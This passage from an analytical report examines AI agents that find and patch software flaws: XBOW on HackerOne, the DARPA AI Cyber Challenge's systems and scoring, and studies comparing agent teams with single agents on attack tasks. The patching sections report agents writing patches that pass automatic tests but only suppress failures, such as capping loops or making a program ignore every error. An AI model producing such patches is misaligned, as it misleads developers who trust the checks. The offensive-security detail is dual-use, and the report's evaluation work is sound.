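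### What the leaderboard rewards

HackerOne ranks its users by reputation points. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, an accepted report earns 7 points, and a bounty adds 10 to 50 more, depending on how it compares with the programme's usual payments. An informative report doesn't lower the score. A hundred accepted reports without a bounty therefore earn 700 points, while ten that each earn the highest bounty grade earn 570. An automated system can rise far in the ranking by submitting many reports, and the ranking doesn't record how many sites it tried or what it spent. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's bounties had so far brought in less than the system cost to run.

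A leaderboard rank can mean little. FireCompass, another vendor, announced in the press release *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) that its agents had come third on HackerOne's American board for businesses. Organisations accepted 19 of the 150 reports it submitted from April to June. The board no longer includes individuals, since HackerOne separated them from companies and other groups in August 2025 after complaints that a single bug hunter shouldn't have to compete with a venture-funded team.

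XBOW's staff did more than the phrase "no human input" in its post suggests. They helped work out which sites each organisation allowed outsiders to test, with at least one mistake (an organisation that banned automatic scanners threw XBOW out). They also built the software that ranked targets by how promising they looked, and HackerOne's rules required people to review each report before submission. De Moor said engineers would adjust the system if a task took more than 100 attempts. The company says the attacks themselves ran without help, but no outsider has published a check of that. The low rate of false findings in XBOW's reports reflects the work of human reviewers as well as validators. De Moor put the system's own false-positive rate at between zero and 10 per cent, depending on the kind of flaw.

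Checking reports has since become the bottleneck for the organisations that receive them. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that submissions have grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports 1.9 times, so the valid share has fallen by about a third. She can't say how much of either increase comes from AI. The software company Elastic received more reports in the first half of 2026 than in the previous two years combined, and now uses agents to sort them at about $2 per report. Elastic says the agents agree with its engineers 85 per cent of the time.

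Sprague thinks people are still better at finding flaws in business logic, such as a refund process that someone can abuse, because the code may not show what the business intended. Her evidence, which she calls suggestive, comes mainly from a survey of researchers who earn money from such flaws. XBOW has meanwhile moved closer to a hierarchical team. Its product page from late 2026 describes separate validators and a coordinator that directs thousands of agents and decides what to test and in what order. A person still led the company's most impressive recent result. In October 2026, XBOW reports, one of its researchers worked with agents for six days to combine three unknown flaws in the Chrome browser into a complete attack, for which Google paid $250,000.

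## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge: seven automated systems and what decided their scores

Unlike XBOW's agents, which only looked for flaws, systems in the AI Cyber Challenge also had to fix them. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research. Teams had to build cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and patch software vulnerabilities without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in the summer of 2025.

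The fullest account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the seven systems' code, the organisers' database and discussions with every team. (This is a different Zhang from the one who wrote the Cybench paper.) Members of three competing teams, including the winner, helped write *SoK*, as did staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest.

The final lasted about 143 hours. The rules prohibited human interaction during it, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025). Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, says the systems had internet access only to the approved language models and the resources needed to build the systems. The organisers released the software in seven phases and allowed twelve hours for a whole codebase or six for a change to one. The 48 scored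 tasks came from 24 open-source projects in C and Java, the largest of which, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines of code. The tasks contained 63 planted flaws, most written by hand so that a model could not recall them from its training data.

### What earned points

A system could submit four things, and the organisers weighted them by how much of a developer's time each would save.

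| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program fail | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether a report from a code-scanning tool is right | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking the items that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value with time, down to half for a last-minute submission. There was also a penalty for wrong answers. Team Atlanta, the winners, give its formula in their own account. If r is the share of a system's submissions that are correct, its score is multiplied by

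1 − (1 − r)^4.

The organisers applied this rule separately to each task, and it penalised occasional guessing much less than frequent guessing. A system that was right nine times in ten lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6 per cent, and one that was right four times in ten lost 13 per cent.

A good patch added to a system's score twice, once on its own and once as part of a bundle, because a bundle that contained a bad patch failed. Of the 99 bundles that counted, 91 were correct. Bad patches caused seven of the eight failures, and linking the wrong items caused the other.

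### Fuzzing, and what a crash proves

All seven systems used fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find any that make it misbehave. A typical fuzzer randomly alters a few sample files, keeps any altered file that reaches code no earlier file reached, and then alters that one in turn. A small program called a harness passes each input to the part of the software being tested. Testers usually also build the software with sanitizers, which are checks that stop it as soon as it makes an error such as reading past the end of a block of memory. The contest took its projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's collection of more than 1,000 open-source projects with harnesses already written.

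A fuzzer doesn't need to understand the program, but it makes little progress when the program rejects almost every input. If the flawed code lies behind a check for one particular four-byte value, a random guess passes the check about once in 4.3 billion tries. A language model can read the check and produce an input that satisfies it. Six of the seven teams used models this way to give their fuzzers better starting inputs. In each case the model wrote a short script to generate the inputs instead of writing them directly.

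A proof of vulnerability in this contest was an input that made the program crash, hang or fail a sanitizer's check. To attack a real installation, someone would still have to deliver the input to it, get past its protections, and turn the failure into something useful, such as running their own code. Several of the planted flaws only made a program loop forever or use up its memory. The scores therefore measure finding and repairing flaws, and they can't show that any of the seven systems could break into anything, which HPTSA and Incalmo had to do to succeed.

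### How the entries divided the work

In most entries, ordinary code rather than a language-model planner controlled what ran next. The teams differed mainly in how many separate approaches they ran and how much freedom they gave the models within each.

Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built Atlantis as a group of separate systems. Three of them look for flaws, one in C, one in Java and one in either language, and if one breaks, the others keep running. The sub-teams that wrote them shared as little as possible and deliberately took different risks. The C system heavily modifies each program when building it, which helps its fuzzers but may fail on an unusual project. The system for both languages doesn't modify the build and relies more on language models.

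Atlantis uses eight patching agents of different designs. Team Atlanta mentions only six in its own account, probably because the other two, Aider and SWE-agent, are general coding agents that other people wrote. Some of the eight are themselves small teams. Atlantis accepts the first patch that passes its checks, so the ensemble resembles the repeated attempts measured by pass at k, except that a different agent makes each attempt.

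Trail of Bits, a security company, took nearly the opposite approach with Buttercup, fixing the steps in advance and using language models only where ordinary tools fell short. Four patching agents form a pipeline. The first works out the cause of the crash, the second chooses a strategy, the third writes the patch, and the fourth studies failures and advises the others. The company avoided expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-priced ones would be good enough if the engineers divided the problem well.

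Theori's RoboDuck gave language models the most control. It uses models and a tool that inspects code without running it to list suspected bugs, then filters out the weak candidates. One agent then tries to make the program reach the suspect code, and another tries to trigger the flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison of the finalists published the day before the results, describes fuzzing as RoboDuck's fallback when its agents fail. RoboDuck's patcher comes closest to a planner with an executor, since a main agent writes the patches and calls a second agent to answer questions about the source code.

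FuzzingBrain came from one of the smallest teams, which had AI write more than 90 per cent of the code. It consists of 23 strategies, each a separate script with its own way of using a language model. They differ in how much code they analyze and what information they give the model. The strategies hardly depend on one another, so a bad one does little harm.

Of the other three, Shellphish's Artiphishell had the broadest range of techniques, with 53 components and a purpose-built platform to launch them. BugBuster, from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on fuzzing to find flaws, with language models in supporting roles. Lacrosse used a task distributor written in Lisp, an old AI programming language, and had several models vote on which suspected bugs to pursue.

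### The scores and what they cost

The table gives the official scores after penalties, along with what each team spent on computing and models.

| System | Proofs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Total | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Buttercup | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | $31,800 |
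| FuzzingBrain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| BugBuster | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | $7,800 |

Atlantis won by 173 points, of which 141 came from patches and bundles. BugBuster had the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth because it earned so little for patches.

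The teams had equal budgets, but Atlantis spent 2.6 times as much as Buttercup. Atlantis, the winner, earned 3.8 points per thousand dollars, compared with 5.5 for Buttercup and 6.6 for RoboDuck. Buttercup and RoboDuck both appear to have broken down partway through, which would also have stopped their spending, so these ratios don't show how efficient either would have been over the full 143 hours.

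The official cost figure is hard to reproduce. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average of about $152 "per competition task". In the slides *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney, the programme's manager, defines a task as one successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle, and puts total spending at $359,000. At $152 each, that would buy about 2,360 successes. The submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues publish imply only about 430 successes, excluding duplicates, or roughly $830 each. Perhaps the official figure includes repeated proofs of the same flaw, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single one. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that at least one system patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, but this overstates the cost of a single system's work because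 seven systems were doing the same job at once.

### Systems that stopped working

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive at first, but Buttercup's score levelled off after the third of the seven phases and RoboDuck's after the fourth. Wireshark, introduced in phase three, was the likely cause. Its 47 harnesses take up about 21 gigabytes each when compiled, or roughly a terabyte in total, which is enough to fill the disks of a system that doesn't delete files it no longer needs. Lacrosse ran out of memory on the machine that scheduled all its other work and never recovered.

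Other systems kept running with serious faults. BugBuster lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted results. Shellphish had set its model budget wrongly. Atlantis failed on every task from Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, while still reporting that it was active.

The winning system, Atlantis, also nearly entered the scored round with a serious bug. It had a rule against patching harnesses, which it recognised by the letters "fuzz" in a file's path. Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the test projects, so the rule could have made Atlantis skip patching altogether. The team fixed the bug, though none of the projects in the scored round turned out to have such a name. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the Atlantis patching agents, notes that any failure in such a system can halt all of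 it.

The explanation based on reliability calls for some caution because it reflects well on the team whose system kept running, and members of that team wrote much of the retrospective. The logs are also incomplete because each team chose what to send to the organisers, and Zhang and colleagues present the causes of the breakdowns as hypotheses. But the timing supports them. Atlantis built its lead mainly from phase three onwards, when many of the flaws were ones that an ordinary fuzzer can find, so a system could score on those without being especially clever as long as it was running.

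Having several agents or subsystems may also improve reliability, which is a separate benefit from better planning or reasoning. Atlantis had separate parts, so one could fail without stopping the rest. Artiphishell had a similarly broad collection of techniques, but problems kept much of it from scoring. Extra components provide backup only if the platform that launches them keeps working, and each one adds another possible point of failure.

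### Wrong answers in bulk

The accuracy penalty decided second place. Before penalties, RoboDuck had 227 points and Buttercup had 220. RoboDuck then lost 16.3 points and Buttercup lost 0.6, so Theori, which built RoboDuck, came third and received $1.5 million instead of $3 million. FuzzingBrain lost 13.5 points but would have been fourth anyway.

RoboDuck got 20 of its 63 counted patches right, and FuzzingBrain got 14 of 60. Atlantis got 31 of 37 right, Buttercup 19 of 24, and Artiphishell all 11 that it submitted. Most of RoboDuck's and FuzzingBrain's incorrect patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, so their low rates don't mean that they were bad at patching in general. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these systems generated many patches in parallel without removing near-duplicates.

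Strategy also affected the scores. RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse sometimes submitted patches for suspected flaws they had not managed to trigger. To limit the risk, they capped the number of these patches and delayed them. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes, FuzzingBrain until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until 30 minutes before the deadline. Atlantis could do this too, but Team Atlanta decided against it after testing it on their own benchmark. They credit RoboDuck with three correct patches of this kind, and consider this remarkable because the models had only the code to work from. Trail of Bits had expected that the teams' grasp of the scoring rules would probably matter most for the final ranking. That seems right for second and third place, but it doesn't explain a winning margin of 173 points.

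### The same flaws under laboratory conditions

The logs often can't show whether a system missed a flaw because it lacked the ability or because something had broken. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran simpler tools on the planted flaws to see which ones a working system should have solved.

To find flaws, the researchers used parallel fuzzing, in which many copies of a fuzzer share their useful inputs. They ran each harness on 16 processor cores for up to six hours and pooled the results of three runs. Plain fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. Java programs in the contest tended to require inputs in stricter formats, and many of their flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle poorly. The fuzzer also had an easier task than the contestants, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that led to a planted flaw, while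 the contestants had 301 harnesses to search.

Together, the entrants found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed, eight in C and fourteen in Java. Fifteen were in tasks where the system received a recent change to the code, so it knew roughly where to look. Others required input that contained compressed data, followed an elaborate file format or matched particular patterns. Language models probably account for most of these finds, since Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain added little else to ordinary fuzzing and each found several of the flaws. Two systems had fuzzers that steer towards chosen code, but in the recent-change tasks they found nothing that the other systems missed.

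This is good evidence that language models add something to fuzzing, but not that teams do better than single agents, because one agent reading the same change might have found the same flaws. Together with the official total of 54 flaws found, the figures also imply that plain fuzzing caught two that all seven systems missed. Such misses often had mundane causes. One flaw in systemd, a core component of Linux, crashes the program only on the second run with the same input, so systems that checked each proof once discarded valid ones. In shadowsocks, a networking program, five separate flaws were on different lines of the same function, and some systems merged them as duplicates.

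Both the fuzzer and the entrants missed seven flaws. Some required the input to pass through several encryption steps, and the models made mistakes in those steps. In another program, a shallow flaw repeatedly made the fuzzer hang, which kept it from reaching deeper flaws.

To test patching, Zhang and colleagues gave two single agents a valid proof and the crash report for each of the 63 flaws. Each agent had three runs per flaw and up to three patches per run. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, ran on a model that the contestants could also have used. It patched 33 flaws correctly for about $120 in model fees. MultiRetrieval, a simple agent that searches the code and writes patches, was one of the eight patching agents Team Atlanta had built for Atlantis. It patched 31 correctly for about $222.

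Together, the two agents patched 36 different flaws. The seven entrants patched 43, including 16 that neither agent patched, but missed nine that at least one agent did patch. In one of those nine cases, building Wireshark used up most of Atlantis's 30-minute limit per flaw. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only these simple techniques throughout the contest would have finished in the top three. Their conclusion is more credible because the group includes the winners, whom it does not flatter.

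### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

To pass an automatic check, a patched program must usually still build, no longer fail on the input that used to make it fail, and pass the project's own tests. Claude Code produced patches that passed all the checks for 53 of the flaws, but two experts who read them judged 20 to be wrong. They judged 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 passing patches to be wrong.

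Many of these patches treated the symptom rather than the cause. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, the agents often just limited the number of repetitions. Others blocked one route to the flaw but left a second open. A patch to libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges, which no test covered. Another, in a Java library that unpacks archives, rewrote links between files when it should only have checked that they were safe. A few patches introduced new bugs.

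The better entrants had lower error rates, with 16 per cent of Atlantis's patches wrong and 21 per cent of Buttercup's. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several proofs, fuzz the repaired program for a few minutes, or have a language model review the result. Artiphishell's perfect record may be partly due to its five minutes of fuzzing after each patch, but it submitted only eleven patches, so it may just have been more selective. Team Atlanta call a patch that passes the checks only "likely correct", because an agent can suppress a failure without repairing anything, for instance by making a Java program ignore every error. *PatchIsland* reports that the contest organisers dealt with this problem by checking patches by hand afterwards.

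The OSS-CRS team, working on a successor project, later found the problem on a larger scale when it reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that 20 to 40 per cent of them were wrong although they had passed every automatic check. Diecks adds that choosing the most promising patch from several systems did at least as well as using the best single system. This gives some support to ensembles, but they have the added cost of generating several patches instead of one, and Diecks doesn't say whether the budgets matched.

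A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong, whereas a captured CTF flag confirms that the attack worked. A planner that trusts an executor's passing tests will therefore accept a bad patch about as readily as a single agent would, unless another agent on the team checks something the tests don't.

### Two sets of official figures

DARPA first announced that the systems had found 77 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 61 per cent. It now says 86 and 68 per cent. The systems' results did not change. Carney's slides, which show the original figures, give 54 flaws found and 43 patched out of 70. An editor's note on DARPA's page says that the contest's administrator later put the number of planted flaws at 63:

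54/70 ≈ 77%, 43/70 ≈ 61%

54/63 ≈ 86%, 43/63 ≈ 68%

The note doesn't explain the change. But Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers left five of the 53 projects unscored because those projects had no harnesses, and that the remaining 48 contained 63 planted flaws. The seven missing flaws were presumably in the five unscored projects. DARPA's page also says at one point that the systems patched 68 per cent of the flaws they identified, but they patched 43 of those 54, or 80 per cent.

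These totals pool all seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any one of them found it. They resemble a pass@7 score in which each attempt comes from a different system. No single entrant did nearly as well, and the best, Atlantis, had 31 correct patches.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, and the counts differ again. On the day of the results, DARPA announced 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in 10 projects, with patches for 12. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives 27, all of which the security firm Ada Logics reproduced while reporting them to the projects. The last two counts come from later checking, which probably explains most of the difference.

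Not all 27 flaws were security problems. Some fell outside what the project regards as a threat. Apache POI, for example, tells its users to expect any kind of error when opening documents. OSS-Fuzz had already found one, and developers had fixed others before the reports arrived. Most of the Java flaws that Zhang and colleagues describe make a program run out of memory. These are real bugs, but many would be of little use to an intruder.

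### Why the contest can't isolate the effect of teams

The two entries that used several different patchers came first and fifth, the two that divided a single patcher among several agents came second and third, and the three with a single-agent patcher came fourth, sixth and seventh. Teams mostly ranked higher, but two of the entries with a single-agent patcher had failures unrelated to the number of agents writing patches. BugBuster lost most of its patch points to a submission bug, and Lacrosse lost its scheduler.

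MultiRetrieval allows a slightly closer comparison because it is part of Atlantis. Alone in the laboratory, it correctly patched 31 of 63 flaws (49 per cent). In the contest, Atlantis as a whole also produced 31 correct patches, but from only 43 correct proofs (72 per cent). The ensemble may have helped, but flaws that are easy to prove may also be easy to patch, and the laboratory agent had to attempt the hard ones too. Unlike Atlantis, however, it had no other tasks competing for its time.

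The seven systems also differed in their models, fuzzers, spending and how readily they submitted guesses, and each had one scored run. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSS-CRS* that the contest scored only each system's output and offered no way to trace a result to a particular technique. Nor can researchers move a part from one system to another. Zhang and colleagues list the lack of an ablation as a limitation of their study. They say the proper method would be to move the techniques onto one platform and measure each with the same resources, which they considered too expensive. The contest therefore shows that entries with several agents can win, but not that having several agents is why they won. Testing that requires experiments that change only the team's structure and keep the budget the same. Other researchers have run such experiments on other tasks.

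### The released systems in 2026

All seven teams published their code, as the contest rules intended. Chin and colleagues examined the released systems more than half a year later and found them largely unusable outside the teams that wrote them. Each depended on the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer exists. Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain have since gained standalone versions, and Artiphishell has a guide to running it locally. Even so, OpenSSF's slide deck *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes the released code as "largely unmaintained".

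In response, Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a common framework for running such systems on an ordinary machine. A user picks a project in the OSS-Fuzz format, chooses one or more systems and sets a spending limit for each. The systems can share proofs, patches and useful inputs. Fixed limits would let researchers make the matched comparison that the contest lacked. After moving Atlantis to the framework, Chin and colleagues found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects. Diecks reports that the total had reached 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects by spring 2026.

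The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, adopted OSS-CRS in April 2026. Georgia Tech (2026) says the framework grew out of a lesson from the contest, that systems working together can outperform any single one. The foundation also hosts FuzzingBrain, which has had the most success since the final. Woeste reports that it has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which developers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. The team behind BugBuster has found twelve in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other programs. These figures are better evidence of practical value than the contest scores because developers have accepted many of the findings. However, Woeste doesn't say how many reports developers rejected or how much human work went into the reports.

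Some of the people involved now work on newer tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reports that in June 2026 Trail of Bits helped found Patch the Planet, a programme that pays researchers to help open-source developers fix bugs with OpenAI's coding tools. More than 30 projects have joined, including cURL, which accounted for six of the contest's planted flaws. The defence contractor Leidos now owns Kudu Dynamics, the contest's organiser. In July, Leidos (2026) announced a product from the Kudu team that uses several language models to find and patch flaws, and described its technology as "validated through DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge".

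## Controlled comparisons of agent teams and single agents

A controlled comparison keeps the model, prompts and tools the same and changes only the number of agents and how they work together. The ablations of HPTSA and D-CIPHER came close by removing the planner from a finished team. Three studies from April and May 2026 compared teams directly with single agents on attack tasks. Their results seem to conflict, partly because each study tested a different kind of team and partly because one put its single agent at a serious disadvantage.

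### More consistent success, but no more challenges solved

Bouchari and colleagues built three designs on GPT-5, each adding to the last. The first is a lone executor. The second adds an evaluator, which reads the executor's reason for each action and scores the action before it runs. The evaluator blocks low-scoring actions and suggests improvements, up to three times per action. It scores only one action at a time, so it can't assess whether the whole attack makes sense. The third design adds a planner, which explores the site with a reconnaissance agent and writes an attack plan. The executor follows this plan, and the evaluator checks actions against it.

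Each design attempted the thirty web challenges three times.

| Design | Solved every time | Solved at least once | Successful runs (of 90) | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 12 | 19 | 45 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and evaluator | 14 | 19 | 50 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 16 | 19 | 53 | $0.59 | 926 s |

All three designs solved 19 challenges at least once, but the full team did so more consistently. On a single attempt, the lone executor would solve 15 challenges on average and the full team between 17 and 18.

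Consistency matters less when the attacker can try again, as in a CTF, where a failed attempt wastes only time and money. If the published averages are per run, the lone executor used $1.80 and 11 minutes per success, and the full team used $1.00 and 26 minutes. In the time the team needed for one attempt, the lone executor could make nearly three, and three were enough for it to solve all 19. The team therefore does better than the lone executor on an equal budget but worse in equal time. Consistency would matter more on a defended network, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

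The lower cost also means that extra spending can't explain the team's gain. This makes the result unusually good evidence that a team of agents can outperform a single agent, but the gain is small. If all the designs solved the same 19 challenges, the lone executor failed 12 of its 57 runs on them and the full team failed four. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in eighteen if the runs were independent, and more often if they were not.

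It is also unclear which agent helped most. Adding the planner saved the most steps, and Bouchari and colleagues conclude that it brought the largest improvement. But adding the evaluator produced five more successful runs and cut the average cost by $0.26, while adding the planner produced three more and cut it by $0.05. No design had a planner without an evaluator, so the planner's effect on its own was not tested.

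The planner seems to have kept the other two agents from repeating themselves without making progress. Without a plan, the evaluator rejected 5 per cent of the executor's steps on easy challenges and 18 per cent on hard ones. With a plan, the rate stayed between 11 and 15 per cent. In failed runs, the full team gave up after about 40 steps on average, whereas the lone executor often used all 50.

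Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, also solved 19 of the thirty challenges. Usage limits restricted it to one attempt at each. On a single attempt, the other designs would solve 15 and 17 to 18, so it did slightly better than the purpose-built team. It could call sub-agents but rarely did, relying almost entirely on reading files and running commands. The result shows that an agent not designed specifically for security can match a team built for the job, but Claude Code used a different model, so its higher score isn't evidence of a better scaffold. It cost $1.26 per challenge, about twice as much as the team.

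### Failures that every design shared

The designs and Claude Code also failed on the same kinds of challenge, and many of those failures had causes that no planner could fix. Of the 23 challenges in which the planner identified the right flaw, the team exploited all but four, and three of those four were the cross-site scripting challenges that need a browser. With a browser, the lone executor might have gained as much as the team.

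The race-condition challenge required actions that overlap in time, but the three designs could take only one action at a time. Claude Code could have started several agents in parallel, but it did not recognize that the attack required this.

None of the agents recognised the flaws in the other seven challenges. They consistently missed errors in business logic because they searched for familiar technical faults instead of working out what the site was supposed to prevent. Adding a planner doesn't help if it misses the same kinds of flaws as the executor.

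In blind SQL injection, the site never displays the database's answers, so the attacker has to infer them piece by piece from the site's behaviour. Here, however, the agents lost track as the exploit and the record of earlier attempts filled the context window. Fresh executors with empty contexts should help with this problem, but the team had only one executor, which carried out the whole attack. The experiment therefore tested the value of a plan and a checker more than that of dividing a long attack among fresh agents.

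If one system fails at a task, others with the same model, tools and blind spot will probably fail too. This limits how much extra agents or extra attempts can help.

### Five structures on twenty small programs

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested five ways of organising agents. The twenty targets were ten Python web services and ten C network programs, each with 15 to 44 lines of code and one deliberate flaw. The agents attacked every target both with and without access to its source code. With three models, this made 600 runs, 120 for each way of organising the agents.

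The structures differ mainly in how many suspected flaws they test:

- The single agent lists its suspicions in order and tests them one by one until an exploit works.
- Three independent agents each do the same with the same prompt, and the system keeps the best result.
- Three voting agents each name one suspicion. The team tests the most popular and, if that fails, the runner-up.
- A central planner also writes an ordered list, but a specialist tests only the first item. If the exploit works, a validator checks it again.
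- A hybrid hierarchy has two branches. One tests the planner's first suspicion and the other tests one alternative.

A run counted as a validated detection if the system named the right kind of flaw and an exploit confirmed it. The table shows the percentage of runs that achieved this, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The cost per run is the published cost per validated finding multiplied by the success rate.

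| Structure | All runs | With source code | Without source code | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.8 | 68.3 (50.0–85.0) | 33.3 (16.7–51.7) | $0.03 |
| Three independent agents | 64.2 | 75.0 (56.7–90.0) | 53.3 (33.3–73.3) | $0.09 |
| Three voting agents | 45.8 | 66.7 (46.7–85.0) | 25.0 (10.0–41.7) | $0.10 |
| Central planner | 36.7 | 53.3 (33.3–73.3) | 20.0 (8.3–35.0) | $0.04 |
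| Hybrid hierarchy | 51.7 | 71.7 (53.3–88.3) | 31.7 (15.0–48.3) | $0.08 |

The intervals are wide because there were only twenty targets, some much harder than others. Comparing two structures target by target removes much of the variation caused by difficulty. Without source code, the independent agents led the single agent by 20 percentage points, with an interval from 8.3 to 33.3, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. With source code, the lead was 6.7 points and the interval started at zero. The hybrid hierarchy succeeded in one more run than the single agent, 62 to 61, at well over twice the cost.

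The type of target and access to its source code mattered more than the structure. Across all five structures, the agents succeeded in 88 per cent of runs on web services with source code and 61 per cent without it. On C programs, they succeeded in 46 per cent of runs with source code and 5 per cent without it. Success rates varied little between models, from 47.5 to 52.0 per cent, but a validated finding cost $0.26 with GPT-5.2 and $0.05 with Kimi K2.

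In 49 runs, all on four of the C programs, the agents named the right kind of flaw but couldn't exploit it. On two of the four, this happened in every run with source code. In Bouchari and colleagues' web challenges, by contrast, identifying the flaw was usually the harder part. The improvement a team needs most may therefore depend on the target. A better planner might help when the agents don't know what to attack, but on these four programs they needed to get better at exploitation.

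### What three attempts buy

The three independent agents never communicate, and each does the same job as the single agent. Running the single agent three times and keeping the best answer would give much the same result. David and Gervais describe the budgets as matched, but this means only that every run had the same limits. In practice, the independent agents together spent about three times as much as the single agent. Their gain comes from making three attempts, so it is not multi-agent uplift in the sense of doing better on the same budget.

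Three attempts also bought less than one might expect. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 50.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been

1 − (1 − 0.508)^3 ≈ 0.88.

The actual rate was 64.2 per cent. Part of the shortfall arises because the formula averages easy and hard conditions, but a gap remains within each condition. The agents achieved 75 per cent with source code, against a predicted 97 per cent, and 53 per cent without it, against a predicted 70 per cent.

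Correlated failures explain the difference. No structure exploited any of the four C programs above in 120 runs, while every run against two of the web services succeeded. Extra attempts make no difference on targets like these. As an invented example, suppose that, of the 120 combinations of target, model and source access, the single agent always solves 46, never solves 30, and solves each of the other 44 one time in three. One attempt at each combination would then succeed on about 61, and three attempts on about 77, the totals that David and Gervais observed. Other splits would fit as well, but this one shows that the average success rate can be near 50 per cent even when trying again helps on only a fairly small group of tasks.

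The single agent spent about $3.50 on its 120 runs and succeeded 61 times. The independent agents spent about $11 and succeeded 77 times, so each of the 16 additional successes cost around $0.47, eight times the single agent's average cost per success. That is still very little money if finding the flaw matters, but at higher prices it might be better to spend the money on adding a missing tool.

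### A planner with one guess

The central planner finished last, behind a single agent that cost less. This is weak evidence that hierarchy harms attack systems, because the planner had very little opportunity to plan. It listed possible flaws but tested only the first, so the run failed if that guess was wrong, whereas the single agent could work through its whole list. The validator could re-check a successful exploit but could not suggest a different flaw, and nothing the specialist learned could change the plan.

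The hybrid design tested two suspicions instead of one and matched the single agent, which supports this explanation. HPTSA's planner and manager can adapt much more, since they can send a specialist back with new instructions or switch to another kind of attack. David and Gervais acknowledge the limits of their designs. Their result is good evidence against committing to one guess, but it doesn't show how well a planner would perform if it could revise its plan.

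The targets also gave a planner little to do. A 44-line program doesn't fill a context window, so a single agent can easily keep track of everything. David and Gervais tried two targets with more than 10,000 lines each in a separate pilot, but they consider that sample too small to change their main conclusions. A larger attack surface would also test how well a planner decides where to spend effort. *CTFExplorer* (2026) argues that benchmarks with one isolated target leave out this strategic side of a real competition, and puts 40 vulnerable web services in a single environment to test it.

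Hierarchy and repetition offer different benefits. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents working on different subtasks provide no redundancy, so the whole task succeeds only if every part does. If three agents each succeed half the time, independently of one another, and all attempt the same task, at least one succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time. If each agent instead handles a different part and the attack needs all three, it succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time.

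But a planner can also assign alternative attacks, only one of which has to succeed. HPTSA's specialists, for example, look for different flaws in the same website. Such a planner could in principle do better than repeated sampling by making sure that its attempts differ, which would help when repeated attempts tend to fail together. A test would compare a planner that chooses three different approaches with three independent attempts at the same total cost. David and Gervais did not test this, because their central planner could try only one approach.

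### CAESAR and the human at the keyboard

*When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain for a hierarchical team called CAESAR, which works in rounds. One agent collects evidence about the target, a second turns it into possible attacks, and a third weighs cost and risk to choose the most promising. An executor equipped for the challenge's category then carries out the plan. A validator reviews the round and saves what proved reliable to a shared memory.

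The test used 25 challenges from a 2021 CTF competition, with five attempts at each and four models. With GPT-5, the team succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts and the single agent in 10 per cent. The team also did better with the other three models.

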